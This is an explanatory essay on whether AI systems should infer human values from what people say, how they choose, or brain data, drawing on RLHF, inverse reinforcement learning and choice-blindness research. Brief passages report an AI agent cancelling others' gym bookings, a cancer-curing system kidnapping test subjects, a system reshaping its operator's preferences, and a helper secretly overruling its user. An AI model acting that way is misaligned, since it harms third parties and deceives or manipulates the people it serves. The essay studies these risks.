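# Reading human values from brains and behaviour, or asking people what they want

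## The question and the kinds of evidence about what a person wants

An AI system that acts for someone has to work out what that person wants. It can use what the person says, what the person does or, where brain measurements are good enough, what happens in the person's brain. These three kinds of evidence can conflict, and all of them can fail to show what would satisfy the person. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems act as people want, have argued since at least the early 2000s about which kind of evidence a very capable system should follow. Economists and philosophers have argued about parts of the same question for much longer.

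Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, an early essay on what a superintelligent AI should aim at, introduces the problem with two boxes. Exactly one of them, A or B, contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond, guesses that it is in box A, and asks a helper for box A. The helper knows that the diamond is in box B. Handing over box A would do precisely what Fred asked, and Yudkowsky gives four ways of stating what is wrong with it:

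- Fred would be disappointed on opening box A and happier on opening box B.
- The helper can predict that Fred, if he takes box A, will look back and wish he had taken box B. If he takes box B, he will be satisfied.
- Fred wanted "the box containing the diamond", and named box A only because of a guess.
- Had Fred known which box held the diamond, he would have chosen box B.

All four favour box B here, but one rests on a feeling, one on a later judgement, one on a goal Fred already has, and one on a choice he would make if he knew one more fact. Suppose the helper could slip Fred a drug that left him delighted with an empty box. He would feel no disappointment or regret, but he would still have wanted the diamond when he asked, and would still have picked box B if he had known.

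It also does not follow that the helper should simply hand over box B. Yudkowsky says the helper could instead advise Fred to ask for box B, open both boxes and let him look, destroy box A with a flamethrower, quietly move the diamond from B to A, or let Fred make his mistake so that he chooses more carefully next time.

### Requests, choices, preferences and values

Fred makes a request when he asks for box A and a choice when he takes it. In economics, a *stated preference* is what a person says they want, in answer to a question or as a request. A *revealed preference* is the ranking of options that a person's actual choices imply, assuming they choose what they prefer. By either measure, Fred prefers box A to box B, but only because he prefers a diamond to an empty box and has guessed wrong about where the diamond is.

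Fred's wish for a diamond comes from his *values*. A person's values are what they care about for its own sake, and their words and choices may express these badly. The example leaves open why Fred wants a diamond. Money would do as well if he plans to sell the diamond to pay off a debt, but nothing else would do if it belonged to his mother.

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) makes a similar distinction between values, which are what people really care about, and preferences, which depend on their current understanding of the options. A person can therefore lose a preference without changing their values, as Fred would lose his preference for box A if someone lifted the lid. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) concludes that preferences are useful evidence about values, because people construct them from their values, norms and reasons, but that an AI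 system should not treat them as the target.

Much technical work ignores the distinction. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 alignment papers and found that 79% neither defined nor described what they meant by values, while 82% used preferences as a stand-in. The sampling partly explains the 82%. The team started from four heavily cited papers on training AI models with human feedback and collected work that cited them, which made a focus on preferences likely. Deciding whether a paper "defines" values also takes judgement, and the annotators agreed about three-quarters of the time. Even with generous allowance for both problems, ignoring the distinction is common.

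Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, separates six things an AI system might follow. They give different answers even for Fred's boxes.

| What the system follows | What that means | What Fred gets |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | It does what the person tells it to do | Box A |
| Expressed intentions | It does what the person means | Box B, since he meant the box with the diamond |
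| Revealed preferences | It does what the person's behaviour shows they prefer | Box A, unless the system allows for his false belief |
| Informed preferences | It does what the person would want if rational and informed | Box B |
| Interest or well-being | It does what is objectively best for the person | Depends on whether a diamond would do him any good |
| Values | It does what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines that | Depends, among other things, on whose diamond it is |

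The last row uses "values" in a moral sense, which covers more than what one person cares about. For example, Fred may care only about the diamond, but it may belong to someone else.

### Speech, behaviour and brain data

Speech is the easiest of the three sources to collect and the only one in which a person can give reasons. If Fred had said "I want the diamond", or if the helper had asked him why he wanted box A, the mistake would have been clear immediately. People can also say what they would want in situations they have never faced, such as an emergency. The weakness of speech is that Fred can report only what he believes about the boxes or about himself.

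Behaviour is attractive as evidence because people act all the time, usually without anyone having to ask them anything. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell proposes that machines should start out uncertain about human preferences and treat human behaviour as the ultimate source of information about them. The main technical method for this is inverse reinforcement learning, which uses observed behaviour to infer a reward function, a rule for how good each outcome is for the person. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the method usually assumes the person acts close to optimally. Fred's case shows how much the results depend on that assumption. An observer who assumes that Fred knows where the diamond is, and sees him take box A, will conclude that he prefers empty boxes.

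Brain data might supply the information about Fred's beliefs that the observer lacks. Researchers train decoders, statistical models that predict a choice, a report or a mental state from brain measurements, and a good enough decoder might detect that Fred believes the diamond is in box A. Yudkowsky imagines an AI system with a complete readout of Fred's brain state. Even with that readout, the system would also need the diamond's actual location, which no scan of Fred will show, and a procedure for inferring what Fred wants from his brain state. Yudkowsky calls that procedure "something complicated" and leaves it unspecified.

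### What changes when the system is very powerful

In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use "artificial superintelligence" to mean a system that outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually all tasks. As a rough yardstick, they suggest a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and that needs perhaps a tenth of the time. A program that is superhuman at only one thing, such as the Go-playing system AlphaGo, does not qualify. They also stress that a superintelligence would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful, because it would still face physical and computational limits. It might be able to find any diamond on Earth, but whether it could find out what Fred values depends partly on whether the evidence contains the answer.

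A system may also be able to find out what people want without being disposed to act on it. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) describes a superintelligent system given the task of curing cancer. Nothing in that goal rules out stealing resources or kidnapping people as test subjects. The system might fully understand that its makers did not intend this and do it anyway, much as people who know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction still use contraceptives.

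*Value learning* is the attempt to build a system that learns what to value from data, instead of having programmers write out its goal by hand. Soares compares it to recognising cats in video. Nobody can write down a formal test for a cat, but programmers can train a system on labelled examples. In the simplest form of value learning, people label outcomes as good or bad, and the system uses the labels to rate outcomes it could bring about. In a more ambitious design, the system builds a model of the person and extracts their preferences from it.

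The alternative is for the system to do as it is told, which gets more dangerous as the system gets stronger. Soares quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell to explain why. Suppose *n* features of the world matter to people and an objective mentions only *k* of them. A system that optimises the objective will often push the other *n* − *k* to extreme values if that gains even a little more of what the objective mentions. Only a strong system can push them far, and any request in ordinary language leaves nearly everything unmentioned. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, an essay on the same problem, sorts genies into those one can safely ask to do what one *should* wish for, those for which no wish is safe, and those that are not very powerful or intelligent.

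Mild versions have already happened. *AIs as Modern Genies*, a September 2026 essay by Schneier and Raghavan, describes an AI agent that got its user into a full gym class by working out how to cancel other people's reservations. The user had asked for a place in the class and had not thought to forbid that method. They note that agents now browse, buy, send email and move money using real accounts and credentials, so a badly worded request can do damage that a chatbot's answer could not.

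Guessing at what a person really wants is also risky. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) analysed a simplified repeated game in which a human gives orders that are sometimes mistaken, and a robot either obeys or acts on its own estimate of what the human prefers. They proved that a robot with a correct model of the human never does worse on average than one that always obeys, and does better if the human is not perfectly rational. This guarantee fails when the model is wrong. A robot whose model leaves out something the human cares about can disobey good orders and do worse than one that always obeys. Suppose Fred wants box A for its carved lid, but the helper's model of him doesn't include any preference about lids. The helper will take his request for a mistake about the diamond and confidently hand him box B. A human helper who did this would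 be irritating, but a superintelligent system could make the same kind of error across a whole economy before anyone could object.

A capable system could also make its inferences come true by changing the person. Soares notes that a system that rates outcomes by its operator's preferences can score well by making those preferences easier to satisfy. Forbidding the system to influence its operator would not solve this, because every question it asks has some influence. Russell argues that something similar already happens on social media, where algorithms that maximise clicks learn to make their users more predictable.

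### What people do not know about their own wants

Fred is wrong about a box, but his case is easy in one respect, because he knows that he wants the diamond and has no conflicting desires. Real people often don't know what they want and have desires that conflict.

People do not fully know their own preferences. Soares writes of operators with "poor introspective access to their own goals", and Russell expects that people will not always be able to put their needs and values into words. Gabriel, drawing on the economist Amartya Sen, points out that people who have lived with deprivation may adapt to it and come to want less. Such a person's sincere survey answers would match their choices, but both would understate what they would want in better circumstances.

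Preferences also conflict. A smoker can want a cigarette and want to be rid of the craving, and will say one or the other depending on when somebody asks. In one version of Yudkowsky's box example, Fred refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B or to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, yet he would still be indignant to find box A empty. Whichever box the helper gives him goes against something he wants. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) adds that values and preferences form a hierarchy, and that neither is necessarily stable or easy to elicit. A system that has found two conflicting wants therefore still has to learn which one the person would put first, and the person may not know.

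### Evidence and authority

The discussion so far has been about evidence of what a person wants, which is a separate question from who has the authority to decide what the system then does. The helper in the example has all the evidence it needs, but it still has to choose between telling Fred and overruling him. If it advises Fred or opens the boxes, he still makes the decision, whereas burning box A takes the decision away from him. Moving the diamond is harder to classify, because Fred gets both the box he asked for and the diamond he wanted but never learns that the helper intervened.

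A person can also have the right to decide even when what they say is poor evidence of what they want. Yudkowsky holds that between friends, if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", even if Fred is wrong. His reasons are that people are bad at working out what others would want on reflection, and too fond of interfering in other people's lives "for their own good". But he does not extend the rule to genies. He sees little moral difference between a genie shooting Fred and a genie explaining that Fred's wish is deadly, then granting it because Fred orders it to stop arguing.

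Gabriel finds it unclear why facts about what someone did, even a perfect record of their choices, should have authority over what an AI system ought to do. He also asks who has the right to choose the principles such a system follows, which we can't settle with any amount of data about preferences.

How much authority a system should gain from better evidence about what people want depends on why people get to decide for themselves. If the only reason is that each person usually knows best what they want, a system that could identify what Fred wants more accurately than he can would have a claim to decide for him. But if people are entitled to run their own lives, mistakes included, the choice of box would still be Fred's even if the system could read his brain perfectly.

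## What people say they want

The simplest way to find out what someone wants is to ask. People can give reasons, describe what they would want in situations they have never faced, and add exceptions. A healthy person can say that, if they were dying, they would not want machines to keep them alive unconscious, unless their daughter was on her way to say goodbye. People can also state higher-order preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences. For example, a smoker can say they want to be rid of the craving, which an observer could not learn from the cigarettes they buy. If the listener misunderstands, the speaker can correct them.

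Economists ask people questions for similar reasons. Nobody trades pristine coastlines, for example, so economists value them by asking people what they would pay to protect them. Smith, Bernheim and colleagues (2013), in *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences Without Choices*, note that economists largely reserve this method for cases where they have no data on closely related choices, because its limitations are well known.

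Asking people what they want works only if they can report their preferences, and it can fail in two ways. A person may have a settled preference but misreport it, because they misjudge themselves or want to look good. Or they may have had no preference until they were asked, and put one together from whatever was on their mind. Psychologists call this a *constructed preference*. A better question or another source of evidence can recover a settled preference, but if the person constructs one while answering, a different question may just lead them to construct a different one.

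### Explaining one's own choices

Nisbett and Wilson made the classic case against self-reports in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). They asked 52 shoppers which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality, and then why. Shoppers preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, but none of them gave position as a reason. When the interviewer asked directly whether position could have had an effect, nearly all of them said no. The experimenters found the position effect by accident, while trying and failing to influence shoppers with the smell of the clothes.

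In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later did quick tasks such as naming a detergent. Students who had learned "ocean–moon" were more likely to say "Tide". Across eight such cues, the average share of target answers doubled from 10% to 20%. The students could remember the word pairs but almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it.

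Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people who explain their own behaviour are mostly applying a general theory about what causes what. Their explanations are right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, and wrong when it is something like the position of a pair of stockings on a table. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, but add that their own predictions about what would influence people were no better.

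Nobody has a settled preference between identical stockings, so the shoppers had none to report. They formed one because they were asked, and they didn't know what had shaped it. This doesn't show that someone who prefers wool to nylon can't say so. *Telling Just What We Know*, a philosophical article from December 2025, makes the related objection that sceptics confuse the psychological causes of a decision with the process of deciding, and that only the process is a proper target for introspection.

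People answer much more accurately when asked how much they cared about things they knew they were comparing. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent. Each home had nine attributes, such as size, kitchen and nearby traffic. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best explained the choices. The average correlation was 0.80 in one study of homes and 0.86 in another, where 1 would be a perfect match. It was 0.57 in a study that used real films. The researchers also described the homes task to 147 decision scientists, who on average predicted a correlation of 0.44.

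Participants might have worked out their weights by looking back at their choices, as an outsider could. To test this, the researchers showed the choices to other people and paid them for accurate guesses about the weights. These observers were clearly less accurate than the participants, which suggests that participants had some knowledge of their weights beyond what their choices showed.

The task made introspection easier by listing every attribute and telling people to pay attention to how they chose. About half of the participants in the homes studies used only one attribute, which is easy to report, although the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 when these participants were excluded. People were worse at describing how they had combined the attributes. Between 35% and 47% identified their full method, compared with about 17% expected from guessing. Still, an AI system that asks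 someone how much they care about a short commute can expect a useful answer, though it should be more careful with answers to "why did you do that?"

### Choice blindness

*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) tested whether people notice when they get the opposite of what they chose. The experimenters showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had rejected, then asked the participant to explain their choice.

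Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Including people who said afterwards that they had suspected something raised the figure to no more than 26%. People with unlimited time to choose noticed more often than people with a few seconds, but still missed most swaps. Whether the two faces looked alike made no difference. Independent raters found the explanations for swapped faces as confident, detailed and emotional as those for real choices. Some people praised a feature that only the rejected face had.

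These people may have had a mild preference and then forgotten which face they picked, so the result doesn't show that they had none. A few explanations fitted only the original choice, such as praise for a woman's smile when the photograph the participant now held showed a solemn face. Johansson and colleagues say that the experiment supports no conclusion about the mechanism.

Later experiments give more support to the view that preferences are constructed. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) cites follow-up work in which the swaps affected people's later choices of faces, and a study in which secretly reversing people's answers to political questions shifted how they intended to vote. *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024) reports the opposite error. Participants rejected outcomes they had wanted because they had reached them by an incorrect action, and this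 also changed their later preferences. If someone's preference changes because they are wrong about what they chose earlier, it can't have been very settled.

### Preference reversals

In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported that people can rank the same two options in opposite orders, depending on whether they choose between them or put a number on each. Here is a pair of bets of the kind that produces the effect, with invented figures:

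- Bet A gives a 90% chance of winning $10.
- Bet B gives a 20% chance of winning $50.

Maya can have one of two bets, A or B, and she takes A because she will probably win something. When then asked for the smallest sum she would accept in place of each bet, she says $8 for A and $12 for B.

These answers contradict each other. If her prices are right, A is worth $8 to Maya and B is worth $12. Since she prefers A to B, she should prefer $8 to $12. A trader could exploit this by selling her B for $12, swapping it for A, and buying A back for $8. Maya would end up with no bet and $4 less than she started with.

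A common explanation is that choosing makes people think about the odds, while naming a price makes them think about the prize, which is also in dollars. If so, Maya has no settled ranking of the two bets. She has reasons on both sides, and which ones she thinks of depends on the question. Alternatively, she may prefer A and be bad at pricing bets, in which case her choice is the answer to trust. Her two answers alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

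Bad pricing is less likely to explain preference reversals when the question is moral. In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues ran six studies with 719 participants on sacrificial dilemmas, in which saving several people means harming one. People could reverse their judgment of which of two actions was more moral depending on how they were asked, even though the questions should have been equivalent.

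### Saying and paying

People also tend to say they would pay more than they actually do. Smith and colleagues describe this *hypothetical bias* as well established, and add that hypothetical answers lean towards options people see as virtuous. For example, Maya might say in a survey that she would give $100 to protect a coastline, but give only $30 when a collector comes to her door.

Economists have tried several fixes. Some ask people how certain they are of their answers. Others urge people to answer as though the money were real, or have them swear an oath to tell the truth. A third approach lets people say they support a project but would pay little for it, on the theory that people often give a high figure just to show approval. Economists also adjust the answers afterwards, using the statistical relationship between the amounts people say they would pay and the amounts they actually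 pay.

Most of these repairs assume that Maya has a settled amount she would pay and that she overstated it, either through wishful thinking or because she doesn't have to pay what she says. The assumption has some support, because answers like hers regularly run too high, and people who were inventing figures would have less reason to err in that direction. But Maya may never have thought about what a coastline is worth to her, in which case she partly invented the $100, and perhaps the $30 too. Correcting her answer to match her payment will predict her payments better, but it tells us what she values only if the payment is the better guide.

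### Asking the same question again

People with settled preferences should give the same answer when asked the same question again. In a landmark 1964 study, Philip Converse found that many people asked the same political question months apart gave answers that looked random.

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people the same questions over ten sessions about which of two patients should get the only available kidney. On controversial cases, people changed their answers about 10% to 18% of the time. They did so more often when the choice was close, and haste did not seem to explain the changes.

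Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger version with 404 people over three to five sessions. The hypothetical patients differed in up to eight ways, including how many children depended on them, how many years of life they stood to gain, and whether they had committed violent crimes. Six of the choices came up twice in every session. On average, people departed from their own more common answer to a repeated choice between 6% and 20% of the time, most often on the choices with the most trade-offs.

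A score of 20% is high on this measure. Someone who tossed a coin every time would score only about 34% to 38%, because the measure counts departures from whichever answer was more common. On the hardest choices, then, people scored more than half what they would have by tossing a coin, while on the easiest they were very consistent.

To understand why people's answers changed, the researchers fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session. Some people changed their answers a lot while their estimated priorities stayed much the same, as one would expect from someone with settled priorities who wavers on close cases. Other people's priorities shifted between sessions, which could mean that they were forming their views as they went along or answering carelessly. Others came to rely on fewer features over time, perhaps because they were getting tired or because they were working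 out what mattered to them.

An AI system should ignore the effects of tiredness on a person's choices but respect a considered change of mind. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't distinguish the two, even over many sessions, and that researchers need to ask people for their reasons. The stocking experiment suggests limits on how far to trust those reasons, but "I was tired" and "I decided that drinking shouldn't count" are at least different answers that a follow-up question can test.

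A close call can also be important. It hardly matters which of two brands of tea Maya gets if her preference changes from day to day. But if she changes her mind about which patient should have the kidney, she may care a great deal about both the children at home and the years of life at stake, and have no settled way to weigh one against the other.

### How AI training asks people

AI developers collect people's preferences on a large scale through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A person, usually a paid rater, reads two answers from a model and picks the better one. The developers use many of these comparisons to train a *reward model*, a second model that scores any answer. They then train the original model to produce answers that score highly.

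To turn comparisons into scores, developers usually assume that a rater picks answer *a* over answer *b* with probability

*P*(*a* over *b*) = exp(*u*(*a*)) / (exp(*u*(*a*)) + exp(*u*(*b*)))

where *u* is how good each answer is by the rater's lights. If the two answers are equally good, the rater picks each half the time. If *a* is one point better, the rater picks it about 73% of the time. The formula allows for mistakes, but it assumes that a single stable set of scores lies behind everybody's answers.

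Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied what happens when raters' answers depend on things the reward model never sees, such as who the rater is, what day it is, or what the rater took the question to mean. They call these things *hidden context*. In their main example, a company trains a chatbot to help students apply to college and asks its users which answers they find helpful. Most of the users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

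Some invented numbers show why. Suppose that 80% of users are well off, and each gains 1 point from an answer that leaves out the grant. The other 20% each gain 10 points from an answer that includes it. Neither group gains anything from the other answer. On average, including the grant is worth 2 points per user and leaving it out is worth 0.8. But a comparison records only which answer a user prefers, not by how much. Leaving out the grant wins 80% of the comparisons, so it gets the higher score.

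Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that this holds generally, given enough comparisons between randomly chosen pairs. The reward model ranks answers by their *Borda count*, the average share of comparisons that an answer wins against the alternatives. They also showed that raters can have an incentive to misreport their preferences. Their partial remedy is to have the reward model estimate a range of possible scores for each answer, so that developers can see where a hidden factor is making the scores vary.

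In the Pell Grant example, everyone has a settled preference and reports it correctly, and the damage happens when the developers combine the answers. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should first check whether the answers are preferences at all. It sorts raters' answers into four types that each need different handling.

| What lies behind the answer | Example | What to do |
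|---|---|---|
| No preference | A rater gives very different scores to the same routine greeting | Drop the answer or give it less weight |
| A constructed preference | A rater's view of a political answer depends on which considerations come to mind | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
| A fault in the measurement | The order of the two answers decides which one the rater picks | Fix the question or screen the raters |
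| A genuine preference | A rater gives the same answer at different times and under different wordings | Use it for training, and preserve real disagreement |

Consistency checks can miss differences in how raters interpret a question. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, and both can still give consistent answers.

The checks can change the data substantially. In two sets of ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistency systematically skewed the results. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. These changes do not show that the remaining ratings were more accurate. In the kidney study, people who weighed more features were less consistent, and people who took longer to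 decide were also slightly less consistent. A developer who removes inconsistent raters may therefore remove some of the most thoughtful ones.

Wu tried the face-swapping trick on 50 raters, who each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. For four of the pairs, Wu then showed them the answer they had rejected, described it as their choice and asked them to justify it. The raters noticed only 18 of the 200 swaps. One rater picked an explanation of why people call Lucifer the morning star, then saw an answer that called Lucifer a planet and praised it as specific and accurate.

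In a separate experiment, Wu reversed some of the labels used to train reward models. Reversing about a sixth of the labels for a small model, or a third for a larger one, halved the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers. With a tenth reversed, accuracy on the usual test fell by only 0.9 percentage points, so a developer would probably not notice. Reversing the labels on close comparisons did much more damage than reversing those on clear ones.

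Choice blindness doesn't by itself put wrong labels into the data, because in ordinary training nobody swaps the answers and the developer records the rater's original click. It does suggest that many raters hold their preferences loosely, and the training experiment shows what could happen if that led to many unreliable labels.

### Better questions, more time and deliberation

Defenders of asking people what they want can reply that most of these experiments asked unfamiliar questions of people who had little reason to care about the answers. Better questions, more time and a chance to think might fix much of the problem. The evidence that better questions help is fairly good. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, survey answers change dramatically when people can say "I don't know", which suggests that some of the opinions recorded in ordinary surveys exist only because respondents had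 to give one.

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, revised in April 2026, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried to get people to answer the way the training method assumes. Participants compared short clips of a vehicle moving around a grid. It loses a point for each move, gains a point for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal. Suppose that in one clip the vehicle picks up a coin while driving away from the goal, and in the other it heads straight for the goal but hasn't arrived yet. Someone adding up the points in each clip will prefer the first, while someone judging the quality of the driving will prefer the second. Most training methods assume that people add up the points. If people are judging the driving instead, the system will learn the wrong thing from their honest answers.

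The researchers tried three ways of bringing people into line with a chosen rule:

- Showing people the relevant totals worked well, but it is of little practical use, because a developer who could calculate the totals would already know what people value.
- Training people to apply the rule also worked well. In a follow-up where people had to carry the training over to a new task, it failed for one of the rules, possibly because it was too tiring.
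- Rewording the question helped only for some rules in some settings.

This remedy suits people whose preferences are already settled. The experimenters had fixed the points in advance, so there was a right answer about what mattered, and the only problem was that people could express it in more than one way. Maya's two bets are a different problem. Training her always to choose by the odds would make her perfectly consistent, but the consistency would come from the researchers.

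Giving people more time helps less than one might hope. With unlimited time, people noticed more of the swapped faces but still missed most of them. In the kidney study, answers were slightly less stable when people took longer to decide, though this may be only because hard cases take longer. Wu recommends having raters state their criteria before they choose. This is reasonable, but Wu did not test whether it makes preferences more stable, and there is little direct evidence so far.

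One advantage of conversation over a survey is that the listener can point out a contradiction. An AI system could show Maya that her answers to the two questions about the bets conflict, and explain how a trader could take $4 from her as a result. She might decide that she had priced B carelessly, in which case the system would have recovered a preference she already had. But she might realise that she had never made up her mind, and do so now. The system would then have helped create the preference it was trying to learn, and if it could predict how she would respond to each wording, it could lead her to either bet. It can reduce that influence by showing her both questions side by side and letting her say which answer she stands by, or that she has no preference.

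## What people's choices show

An observer who distrusts Maya's answers can watch what she buys instead. Purchases cost money, which gives her a reason to choose carefully. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson built a theory of consumer behaviour on what people buy. He wanted economics to work only from prices, budgets and purchases, without claims about what goes on in shoppers' heads.

### Revealed preference

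Suppose apples cost $1 and pears cost $2. Maya spends $10 on six apples and two pears. She could have bought two apples and four pears for the same money, so on Samuelson's theory she has revealed that she prefers the apple-heavy basket. The next week pears go up to $3, and she spends $14 on two apples and four pears. The apple-heavy basket would have cost only $12, so her choice now reveals the opposite preference.

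Samuelson's consistency condition, which economists call the weak axiom of revealed preference, forbids this. If someone picks A when they could have afforded B, they must not pick B when they could have afforded A. Maya's choices would have been consistent if she couldn't have afforded the apple-heavy basket the week she bought the pears, because she would not have been turning it down.

A stronger condition also forbids circles, such as choosing A over B, B over C and C over A. Economists later proved that a shopper who meets this condition behaves *as if* they gave every basket a score and bought the highest-scoring one they could afford. The rule that assigns the scores is called a *utility function*. The theorem holds even if the shopper has no scores in mind, and it doesn't explain why one basket scores higher than another.

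Amartya Sen attacked the theory on this point in two essays, in 1973 and 1977. In the 1977 essay, two boys find a large apple and a small one. One boy tells the other to choose, and the other takes the large apple. The boy who offered the choice complains that this was unfair. The other asks which he would have taken, and when he says the small one, replies that he has no complaint, since he got it. But the boy who offered the choice would have taken the small apple only out of politeness, and would have liked the large one. Sen uses the term *commitment* for acting on a principle even though it leaves one worse off. Choices can also come from habit, or from a false belief like Fred's about the diamond.

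Defenders of revealed preference can say that politeness is just another of the boy's preferences. That works for predicting which apple he will take, but less well for a system that is supposed to benefit him. Suppose Maya visits her aunt every Sunday. Her behaviour looks the same whether she goes out of duty or because she loves the visits. If she goes out of duty, she may be grateful to an AI assistant that finds someone else to go, but if she loves the visits, the same help would take away the best part of her week.

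Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) make the same point in *Full-Stack Alignment* about someone who puts career before relationships, which could reflect ambition or social pressure. To repair the theory, some economists leave out choices made under distorting conditions such as addiction, and others use "laundered" preferences, from which they have removed the effects of bias. Edelman and colleagues answer that choices can't settle which conditions are distorting, so every repair needs a judgement from outside the theory.

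### Inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a person's reward function from their behaviour, carries revealed preference over from shopping baskets to sequences of actions. Ng and Russell (2000) gave IRL its first algorithms in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their method goes roughly like this:

1. List the states a person can be in, the actions available in each, and where each action is likely to lead. The observer knows all of this and lacks only the rewards.
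2. Record what the person does in each state.
3. Assume that the person always acts optimally. Each action they passed up then gives a condition that the true reward function must meet.
4. Find all the reward functions that meet every condition, and pick one.

The condition in step 3 compares what the person did in state *s*, written *a*\*, with each alternative *a*:

Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*\*) *V*(*s*′) ≥ Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *V*(*s*′)

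Here *P* is the probability that an action leads to a new state *s*′, and *V*(*s*′) is the total reward the person can expect from *s*′ onward if they keep acting as usual. In words, no other available action would have led to a better future on average.

Suppose Maya comes to a fork every morning and always turns left to the bakery instead of right to the park. The condition requires only that the bakery be worth at least as much to her as the park. Rewards of 10 and 1 satisfy it, as do 1 and 0, and even 0 and 0, because if she values neither place, she loses nothing by going to the bakery. Ng and Russell call this problem *degeneracy*, and they suggest choosing the reward function that makes the observed behaviour stand out most from the alternatives. If the size of rewards is capped, that rule would give the bakery the highest possible reward and the park the lowest. The observer would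 get a definite answer, but it would imply that Maya loves the bakery and hates the park, which her walks don't show.

Researchers accept this trouble because a reward function is more useful than a record of habits. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a person who avoids spinach at home. A machine that has learned that the person dislikes spinach can predict what they will do in a restaurant it has never seen, which it couldn't do if it only copied their movements in the kitchen.

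### Choices with some noise

Real people don't always choose what they like best, so most later methods assume that they choose better options more often. The usual formula, which *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* discusses under the name Boltzmann rationality, makes the probability of an action proportional to the exponential of its reward:

*P*(*a*) ∝ exp(*β* × *R*(*a*))

The number *β* measures how reliably the person picks the better option. When *β* is zero, they choose at random, and as it grows, they come closer to always choosing the best option. The previous section used the same formula for raters, with *β* set to 1.

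Say Maya passes a buffet every day and takes fruit over cake 73% of the time. The odds are about 2.7 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1, so *β* times the gap in reward between fruit and cake is about 1. The gap could be 1 with a *β* of 1, or 0.25 with a *β* of 4. Her choices fit both pairs of values equally well, and watching her for another year would not show which is right.

This matters when a system compares people. Suppose Maya's *β* is 1 and she likes fruit over cake by a gap of 1. Fred has the same gap but chooses more carefully, with a *β* of 4, so he will take fruit 98% of the time. A system that assumes a *β* of 1 for everyone will infer that Fred's preference for fruit is four times as strong as Maya's, and might give him the last pear.

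Now suppose that the cake was nearer. If the effort of reaching for the fruit offsets 0.5 of Maya's liking for it and *β* is 1, her choices reflect the gap in liking minus 0.5. The gap must then be 1.5, and a system that ignored the distance would understate how much she prefers fruit. Alternatively, on some days she may just grab the closest plate without weighing anything up. If that explains every slice of cake, she took fruit whenever she thought about it, and the data put no upper limit on how much she prefers it.

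Swapping the plates would help distinguish the two explanations. The effort explanation predicts that the person will then choose fruit 88% of the time, while the grabbing explanation predicts fruit every time. But the observer would have to suspect that distance matters to think of this test.

### Inferring the mistake along with the preference

The model in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) infers people's preferences from their choices, while allowing for false beliefs and a tendency to overvalue rewards that come soon. It divides the value of a reward *d* steps away by 1 + *kd*, where *k* measures impatience. Someone who discounts rewards this way may take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. When day 30 comes, they will want the $100 instead.

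Some people foresee this and others don't. In the paper's example, Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, which passes a doughnut shop, and gives in when she gets close. Beth has similar tastes but foresees the temptation, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. The program models many possible people, who differ in their tastes, beliefs, impatience and the randomness in their choices, and gives more weight to those who would probably have walked the observed route.

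In one test, a person goes to the doughnut shop twice and to the café once, after taking a longer route to the café. The program gave a 59% probability that the person prefers the café despite visiting the doughnut shop more often, because the detour makes sense for someone avoiding temptation. A model that left out impatience inferred a preference for doughnuts and had to treat the detour as a random error. Of 50 people who saw the same routes, 54% thought the person preferred the café.

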